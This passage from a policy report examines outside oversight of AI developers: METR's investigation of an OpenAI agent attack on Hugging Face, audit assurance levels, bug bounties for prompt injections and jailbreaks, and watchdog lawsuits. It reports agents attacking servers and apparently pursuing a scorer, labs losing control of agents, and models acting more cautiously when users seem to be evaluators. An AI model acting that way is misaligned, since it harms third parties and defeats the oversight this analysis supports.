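These weaknesses affect the investigators' account of motives more than their findings about the scale of the attack. The findings about scale are fairly reliable because the investigators had the message board's contents and could check by sampling whether their transcripts were nearly complete. Their account of motives is less reliable because they did not have time to carefully inspect the model's classifications, which labeled 97 of 100 agents as interested in the scorer.

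### What OpenAI let them publish

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had marked a cut.

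METR depends on good relations with the companies it examines. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry influenced their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this worry because they would not need an invitation.

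*The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave the outside researchers access voluntarily and did not have to publish so much about the attack. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) says that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

### What most assessments miss

Most outside assessments get much less access than METR had. According to Brundage and colleagues, the public information they rely on rarely shows the exact test conditions, whether the results hold more generally, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. When developers grant deeper access, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

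Many evaluations also examine a single model in isolation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, including its information security, how it makes safety decisions, and how it uses models internally. They argued in January 2026 that a model could cause harm even if it was never sold, and the attack on Hugging Face confirmed this six months later.

Audits also go out of date. Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, so a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Deep periodic reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and a major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review.

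The table sets out their four levels of assurance, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides about a particular system | Whether claims about that system hold up, if the company's information is accurate | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
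| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including about the company as a whole | How well the company manages its risks, with less reliance on its word | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Firmer findings about the whole company, but not that major deception is impossible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's evidence independently | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

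The METR investigation is hard to assign to a single level. The investigators had much more access to raw reasoning and staff than most assessors get, and their sampling tests made them less reliant on OpenAI's word. But they covered only one incident and could not assess the company's safeguards, which an AAL-2 audit would do. They also had to accept OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, although they saw no sign of redaction.

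### Access to people

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors mainly need to talk to staff. He said an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had put together the datasets.

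A later dispute may make such conversations harder. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the beginning of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied firing the three over safety concerns or for speaking out, and said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three also feared OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied.

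Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may become more cautious with investigators unless they know exactly what they may share. A statute that gives auditors the right to interview staff would work better if it also protected staff who answer their questions.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have much the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She and Chiodo also worried that working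 beside a company's employees every day would make evaluators reluctant to criticize them.

### Models that behave differently for different people

Even with full access to a model, an evaluator may not see how it behaves for other users. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical.

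The effects were small on average, so ordinary tests still have some value. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed they had recognized the user, and that this no longer happens with newer models. An evaluator might therefore record unusually careful behaviour without any sign that the model was reacting to her.

Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour in real use, when nothing signals that it is being checked. Evaluators would need access to records of that use, which developers hold. Steinhardt objected that sampling real use does not help evaluators anticipate new problems.

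### Have outside findings changed what companies do?

In the METR case, an outside finding made OpenAI collect and share more evidence. It is harder to show that the investigation made OpenAI's models safer. The company announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring in the same week that METR published. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. But OpenAI had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike and was running its own inquiry, so it might have made the same changes without METR.

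A more direct case came in October, when METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes. An audit law could require evaluators to return and check the fixes, so that the public would not have to rely on the company's account.

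### Who could carry out compulsory audits?

California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But Krywko found that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit, so there is no agreed way to count the organizations that could do one. METR, Redwood Research and Transluce have published relevant findings this year. The field is small compared with the task; the Hugging Face investigation, for example, was carried out by three people.

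AVERI, the auditing institute, was seeking the equivalent of $6.5 million a year for its 14 staff. If it had to buy as much AI analysis as METR used, a single investigation would take about 6% of that budget before salaries. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants developers to log such incidents and submit the most serious ones for deeper investigation. Most would probably cost far less to examine than an attack by 700 agents, but evaluators would still have to choose among them.

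Time also limits what outside evaluators can check. The METR team needed four weeks from its agreement with OpenAI to publication. At that pace, a three-person team doing nothing else could complete about 13 investigations a year, each covering one incident and a short list of questions. An audit of a whole company would need more people and a wider range of skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because auditors cannot properly examine work that none of them knows how to do.

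Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract specialized work, and they recommend an accreditation programme so that the field can grow without lowering its standards. They also suggest using AI to summarize material too sensitive to share with auditors directly. That could save a lot of work, but auditors would then face the same difficulty as METR, and might not be able to check the summary against the original.

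The laws that will require or license outside checks leave little time to build this capacity. Illinois's audits begin on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for certifying verification organizations. If qualified auditors are still scarce, developers may have to hire less experienced firms, and the first compulsory audits are likely to depend heavily on what the companies choose to show the auditors. Legislators could reduce that risk by starting with a few developers and a narrow set of questions, and by requiring auditors to state how much of the relevant evidence they saw.

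## Can bug-bounty hunters and independent red-teamers enforce safety rules?

Bug-bounty hunters and independent red-teamers can find flaws in publicly available AI products, but they cannot make a company fix them. Red-teamers look for weaknesses by trying to make a system fail or cause harm. There are many bounty hunters. Google paid 632 outside researchers from 68 countries in 2023 across all its bounty programmes, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025).

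### How a bounty works

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for | Company |
| Report | A researcher describes a flaw and shows how to reproduce it | Researcher |
| Triage | Staff check whether the flaw is real, new and serious | Company |
| Fix | Engineers repair the flaw, or the company decides to live with it | Company |
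| Payment | Reviewers set the reward, usually below a published maximum | Company |
| Disclosure | The company or the researcher publishes the flaw, usually after the fix | Both, under the programme's terms |

When Google's security engineers triage a report, they rate its quality and the flaw's severity and impact. Wang and colleagues say that most reports lead to no confirmed bug in a product. Reviewers can also reduce a reward, for example because the flaw is hard to exploit. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an issue that the company already knows about earns nothing. Researchers cannot see what Google already knows, so they have to trust the company when it says an issue is not new.

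The last step usually follows a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher keeps the details secret for an agreed period so that the company can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual period as 90 days.

### What frontier developers pay for

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older bounty for security flaws. The new program covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account restrictions. One example is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a user's agent will read, so that the agent hands over the user's private data. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify, although a criminal could try a less reliable one on many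 people.

OpenAI's own teams triage the reports. When it announced the programme, the company set no deadline for fixes and did not promise to publish results. The top reward at launch was $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI pays far more for ordinary security flaws, for which it raised the maximum to $172,000 with bonuses in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A skilled hunter who wants to earn a living therefore has good reason to look for security flaws instead of safety problems.

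OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company handles the most dangerous ones in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from April to June and covered one model in one desktop product. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions without triggering moderation.

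Anthropic has let outsiders test some safeguards before release. After running an invitation-only programme for its public models, it gave participants early access to a new safeguard system and offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later round, which raised the maximum to $25,000 for another unreleased system and concentrated on jailbreaks that could help someone misuse Claude for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes.

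Google's AI bounty has a top base reward of $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A hunter who found the same prompt injection in OpenAI's and Google's agents could therefore earn a reward only from OpenAI. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that, before this programme began, Google had paid just over $430,000 over roughly two years for flaws in its AI products. METR's team used almost that much in AI credits on the Hugging Face investigation alone.

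A bounty hunter can test only the products and safeguards that a company gives her. She cannot learn whether the company follows its own safety framework or how well it monitors the agents it uses internally. She also cannot test internal research models, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would attack its systems alongside its own staff, but OpenAI chose Cathedral as a partner.

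### The risks of testing without an invitation

A red-teamer who works outside these programmes risks losing her account and, at worst, being sued. Outsiders have still made important discoveries this way. Longpre and colleagues list attacks that used less common languages to get past safeguards, and ways for customers to remove a model's protections through fine-tuning (further training) without the developer noticing.

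In 2024 the terms of service for the most popular AI systems prohibited much independent red-teaming, and companies could close a tester's account without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Losing several paid accounts without a refund can cost hundreds of dollars, and a researcher who loses access may also have to abandon other projects.

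Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds her authorized access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around technical protections on copyrighted work. Lawyers disagree about how the first law applies to someone who only types clever prompts. But when OpenAI tried to get a *New York Times* lawsuit dismissed, it argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

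Other researchers also told Longpre and colleagues that they worked on less sensitive problems for fear of reprisal, and that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help with access. These accounts came from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do safety research, so Longpre and colleagues could not say how many others had given up.

They proposed two safe harbors for testers, unlike the shield in Dean Ball's plan, which would protect developers. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. Under the technical one, it promises not to penalize testers' accounts for the research, and to offer an appeal if it suspends a tester by mistake. Longpre and colleagues also suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for testers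 and take responsibility for any misuse. They insisted that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

A company's promise cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. Serious breaches of either law can be crimes, and some images are illegal to generate even as a test. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw that policy, and it was written for security rather than for AI safety more broadly.

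In a 2025 paper, Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared centre to pass each report to every company affected, since one jailbreak often works on several models.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found its limits unclear. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, now records separately whether a client offers a safe harbor for AI research. Anthropic (2026) closed its disclosure programme to new reports in May and now sends researchers to its main bounty. In the closed programme's entry, HackerOne's standard safe harbor is marked as in force and the AI field is empty.

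Lawmakers have done less. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for AI safety research. The inspection rights in Illinois's law and the EU's AI Act don't extend to uninvited testers.

### What higher rewards buy

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that money can direct hunters to the most serious problems. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important products from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 confirmed vulnerabilities from 487 researchers.

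Reports of high-severity flaws rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, while the average reward rose from about $2,300 to $7,600. Google's monthly spending on these rewards therefore grew from roughly $23,000 to $116,000, an increase of about $17,000 for each additional flaw reported. These figures exclude the wages of the engineers who read the reports.

The rewards may not have caused all of this increase. The statistical evidence is strongest for flaws in the most important products, which rose by three a month. Two Google programmes that had not changed their rewards saw no significant rise. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and experienced hunters shifted to more valuable flaws. If AI safety researchers respond similarly, the best hunters will tend to go elsewhere because OpenAI's rewards for safety flaws are much lower.

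The study ends in December 2024, just before AI tools made it cheap to write a convincing report.

### When nobody has time to read the reports

The curl project shows how quickly reports can overwhelm the people who check them. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. In September 2025, it received three or four security reports a week, and seven experienced maintainers usually answered within an hour, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2025).

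By then many reports were AI-written accounts of flaws that did not exist. The share of reports the team could confirm fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Stenberg tried banning people who submitted such reports, but they could open new accounts the next day. On 1 February 2026 the project ended its bounty.

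The fake reports mostly stopped, but the total number of reports rose. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the volume at about double the 2025 rate, with 15–16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities. Almost all the reporters were using AI. Ending the rewards may have driven away people hoping for easy money, but the AI tools had also improved, so curl's experience doesn't show how much each change mattered. It does show that people will send many reports without being paid.

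Good reports turned out to take more work than bad ones. Stenberg (2026) said in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that each good report takes hours or days to assess, and that different people running the same tools submit duplicates. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* that it received about ten reports a day for several days in October. At four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five people full-time.

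curl responded by moving its less serious cases into the open. Since 26 October, researchers have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that anyone can help to assess and fix them, while the project keeps the worst ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. Ten days later, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium, Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

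Frontier developers have far more money for triage than curl does, and they can use their own models to sort reports, but wealth has not solved the problem for Google. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that on 1 October Google suspended most of its bounty for open-source software until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. Its separate AI bounty stayed open.

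### What would a formal power change?

A legislature could require developers to answer reports, have a regulator run its own bounty program, or give testers a right to publish their findings after a deadline. Each option would reduce the company's control, but could also lead to extortion, large numbers of duplicate reports, or leaks of dangerous information.

A **duty to answer** would require developers to acknowledge each report, decide by a fixed date whether the flaw was real, and give reasons. Under its own voluntary policy, the curl project already acknowledges each report and explains any rejection. A legal duty would not give blackmailers a new threat, and the details would stay private. The greater danger is that anyone with an AI model could flood a company with reports it had to answer by law. The law could limit this by covering only reports that include a working demonstration,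 and by letting a company send one answer to everyone who reported the same flaw.

Even so, a company could reply on time that it did not intend to fix anything. The duty to reply would have more force if serious unresolved reports went to a regulator that could order a fix. The hunter would then have the third power on the ladder, a way to reach the state that the company cannot block.

In a **regulator-run bounty**, officials would set the scope, judge the reports and pay the rewards. They could pay for jailbreaks that Google excludes, or for a prompt injection that works 40% of the time. They could also offer high rewards to draw skilled people to the gravest risks. At the $17,000 that Google paid for each additional severe flaw, $1 million would buy about 59, though AI safety flaws may cost more or less. Hunters would still see only public products unless the law also gave them further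 access.

Fixed prices would leave little room for haggling, but a hunter could still threaten to sell a flaw to a criminal if the official reward was too low. Duplicate reports would be a bigger burden, because the regulator would need many technical experts to sort them, and governments often struggle to hire such people. Paying only the first person to report a flaw would save money but not the time spent sorting reports. The regulator would also hold a collection of unfixed flaws from every major developer, which spies and criminals would want to steal.

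A **right to publish** would let a tester disclose a flaw that the developer had not fixed within, say, 90 days, without fear of a lawsuit or an account ban. This would put the most pressure on companies, because bad publicity can drive customers away. It also carries the greatest risk of extortion, so the law should withdraw protection from anyone who demands payment for silence. Duplicate reports matter less here, because the 90 days could run from the first report for everyone, and attackers could probably find a flaw anyway if several people have found it with the same tools.

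Leaks are the hardest problem. Once the curl team has confirmed a software flaw, the repair is usually quick, but a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen may also work on other companies' models, including downloaded copies that no developer can recall. Publishing the prompt after 90 days could do more harm than the developer's delay in fixing it.

Leaving the decision to the company would not be a good answer either. OpenAI's plan for flaws that AI finds in other people's software lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of them first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). If the same rule applied to flaws in OpenAI's models, OpenAI would control what the public hears about its own failures.

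curl's division by severity is a better starting point. Testers could publish minor flaws in full. For the gravest ones, they could announce after the deadline that a flaw exists, how serious it is and how long the developer has known, while giving the method only to the regulator and the affected companies. An independent body would have to decide which flaws were too dangerous to publish, because a developer would be tempted to put every embarrassing one in that category.

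## Can watchdog groups enforce the rules through complaints and lawsuits?

Watchdog groups can find breaches of AI safety law and publicize them, but so far they have needed officials to act on what they find. In other fields, American legislators have let private groups sue polluters, sue on the government's behalf for a share of any money recovered, and arrest people for cruelty to animals.

### What the public can report in California

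SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and only the attorney general can seek penalties. The public's formal role is to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Outsiders will rarely know whether an incident involved internal use.

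Few events qualify as reportable incidents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also lists theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but these count only if someone is hurt or killed. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so anyone reporting it would probably have had to argue that it fell under the deception clause.

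A developer can break the law by ignoring its own framework without causing an incident. Watchdogs are best placed to spot this kind of breach, but the incident-reporting channel doesn't cover it. They can write to the attorney general, who does not have to act. CalMatters notes that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so watchdogs can't easily build on each other's work. The state's first summary for legislators is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

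### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026 a small nonprofit, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. Midas argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had not put them in place.

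OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

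Ambiguity may be a good defence. Before SB 53 passed, legislators exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Midas made another, simpler charge in September. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework that promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The company said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to assessments under its older framework. Midas replied that the older framework did not assess loss of control.

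The second complaint was stronger because anyone could check it by reading OpenAI's documents. Even so, the state could collect at most $3 million for three violations.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did act against OpenAI that autumn, but over the Hugging Face attack. His office announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint does accuse OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which resembles Midas's charge, but this is weak evidence that Midas influenced the case. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the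 suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major lab had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

An earlier complaint may have been more successful. In 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen twice urged Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, the second time in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. His office investigated the company's restructuring for about a year and a half and won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). But Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, was suing over the same issue, and the state might have acted without Public Citizen's urging.

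Bonta's suit also suggests that a watchdog group can learn little on its own. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state says that even with subpoenas it got mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit against it to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticized the company. American courts let the parties to a case subpoena outsiders who may hold relevant evidence. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas, including the Midas Project and Encode.

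Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner to serve him. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, including messages about SB 53, a bill Encode had co-sponsored that was then before the legislature. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, said OpenAI asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He also said insurers later refused to cover Midas because of the dispute.

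Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing the groups, because Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and several had started campaigning against the restructuring at around the same time. He said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode and Midas said they had received no money from Musk.

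A court could reasonably want to know whether a competitor was paying for a campaign, but OpenAI could have asked about that without seeking a group's messages to legislators about a separate bill. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's mission alignment work, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

The subpoenas did not silence the groups. Midas filed its first SB 53 complaint a few months later, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which had also received a subpoena, now helps represent nonprofits suing OpenAI. Smaller groups may have decided to keep quiet without anyone knowing. SB 53 offers critics little help because its whistleblower rules mainly protect employees. Even outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

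### Who has standing to sue?

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new frontier models. They could not sue under SB 53, so they relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers almost any business practice. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites cyberattacks by AI agents and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe.

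Nonprofits that sue in federal court first need standing. They must show a concrete injury of their own that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a ruling could remedy. Congress cannot waive this requirement. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that conservation groups lacked standing even though the Endangered Species Act said "any person" could sue. Two of the groups' members had said they hoped to return to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see endangered animals, but they had no definite plans.

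Hugging Face could easily meet this test because agents broke into its servers, but a group that fears a future disaster would struggle to meet it. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI's threatened harms, according to the Associated Press's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024, when it ruled that doctors who opposed an abortion drug could not create standing by spending money to fight it.

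California's courts are more generous about who can sue. The state once let anyone sue under its Unfair Competition Law, even without an injury. In the early 2000s, the Trevor Law Group used the law against thousands of small garages and restaurants over minor violations and pressed them to pay quick settlements. In 2004, voters restricted private suits to people who had lost money or property. But in 2023, California's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association met this test by diverting staff time to counter an insurer's policy, as long as it had not spent the time on the lawsuit itself. The AI plaintiffs therefore have a real chance of being allowed to sue, but they would still have to persuade a judge to stop much of an industry.

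A broad right to sue would be open to people who want faster AI development as well as to safety groups. AI users in Florida and California have sued four developers over an agreement to slow down, which the users call an illegal restraint on competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

### Citizen suits against polluters

The Clean Water Act of 1972 has the best-known system for letting citizens enforce a safety rule. A factory needs a permit that limits what it may discharge into a river, and it must regularly test its discharges and file the results publicly. A group that finds a violation in these reports follows a fixed procedure:

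1. It sends notice to the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and waits 60 days.
2. If the company is still in violation and neither government has brought and diligently pursued its own case, the group may sue.
3. The judge can order the company to comply and can fine it more than $60,000 a day for each violation.
4. The fine goes to the US Treasury, but the judge can make the company pay the group's legal costs.
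5. If the two sides settle, the Justice Department gets 45 days to review the terms.

The notice period gives the government the first chance to act. Companies can exploit this, as the waste firm Laidlaw did in South Carolina in 1992. After Friends of the Earth gave notice over mercury from its plant, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state and Laidlaw settled for $100,000 on the last day before Friends of the Earth could sue.

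A federal judge found that the state had not pursued the case diligently, so the citizens' suit went ahead. Laidlaw had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The judge fined it $405,800. That was about four times the state's settlement, but only 37% of the roughly $1.1 million Laidlaw had saved by not complying. He thought the legal costs would add to the deterrent.

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the group had standing to sue, although the judge had found no proof of damage to the river. The Court held that members were sufficiently injured because their reasonable fear of the mercury had stopped them from swimming and fishing there.

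Citizen suits have been most useful when officials lost interest in enforcement. When EPA enforcement fell sharply in the early 1980s, national environmental groups searched company reports for violations and filed many lawsuits. Critics such as the political scientist Michael Greve objected that the groups chose cases that were easy to prove and would recover their legal fees, even if the pollution did little damage. Citizen suits can do little about farm runoff, a major source of water pollution, because most of it falls outside the permit system.

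These suits can also take more than a decade. Environmental groups sued ExxonMobil under the similar Clean Air Act in 2010 over emissions from a complex in Baytown, Texas, and a federal appeals court upheld a $14.25 million penalty in December 2024. A frontier developer would have replaced its models many times in that time.

### Suing for a share of the money

In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of any money recovered. The main American law allowing these suits is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against suppliers who cheated the Union Army. The person who sues, called a relator, files the case in secret and gives the Justice Department her evidence. The department has 60 days to investigate, though judges often extend this to years. It can then take over the case, leave her to continue alone, or ask the judge to dismiss it.

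Under the False Claims Act, a defendant that loses pays three times the government's loss plus penalties. The relator, the private party who sues on the government's behalf, usually gets 15–25% of the recovery if the government joined the case and 25–30% if it did not. She doesn't need an injury of her own, because the Supreme Court treats her as the holder of part of the government's claim. Congress can therefore solve the standing problem by offering outsiders a share of the recovery, but only where the government itself has a claim.

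In the 2025 fiscal year, settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act passed $6.8 billion, a record. More than $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits, which private parties file on the government's behalf. They filed 1,297 new suits that year.

The government joins around a quarter of qui tam suits or fewer, but up to 2021 those suits produced more than nine-tenths of the money recovered. The government can choose the strongest cases, so this gap does not prove that its help causes the larger recoveries. A determined relator can sometimes win without that help. In 2022 the drug company Biogen paid $900 million to settle a suit that a former employee had filed ten years earlier and that the government had declined to join. That settlement alone was enough for declined cases to bring in more money than joined ones that year.

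The act could already apply to an AI developer that lied to a government customer. In 2025 a Georgia Tech research body paid $875,000 to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to the Defense Department, in a case brought by two former members of the university's cybersecurity team. But a developer that breaks a promise to the public has not necessarily cheated the government out of money.

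Watchdog groups would rarely make good relators, because judges usually dismiss suits based on allegations that are already public unless the relator is an original source of the information. Midas, for example, built its complaint from OpenAI's own publications. An employee who knew about a hidden test result would make a much better relator, and a reward of millions of dollars might persuade her to risk her career.

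### Texas's $10,000 lawsuits

Texas's SB 8, which took effect in September 2021, banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. It relied on private lawsuits for enforcement and barred the state's own officials from enforcing it. Almost anyone could sue a person who performed or helped with a banned abortion and, if they won, collect at least $10,000 per abortion plus legal fees. Defendants who won could not recover their own fees. Because no official enforced the ban, clinics had trouble finding anyone they could sue to block it in advance, and the US Supreme Court let it stay in force.

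Hardly anyone sued, but clinics stopped providing the banned abortions almost at once. University of Texas researchers found that abortions in the state fell by about half in the first month, compared with a year earlier. Clinics could not predict how many people might sue or in which county, and even winning would cost them money.

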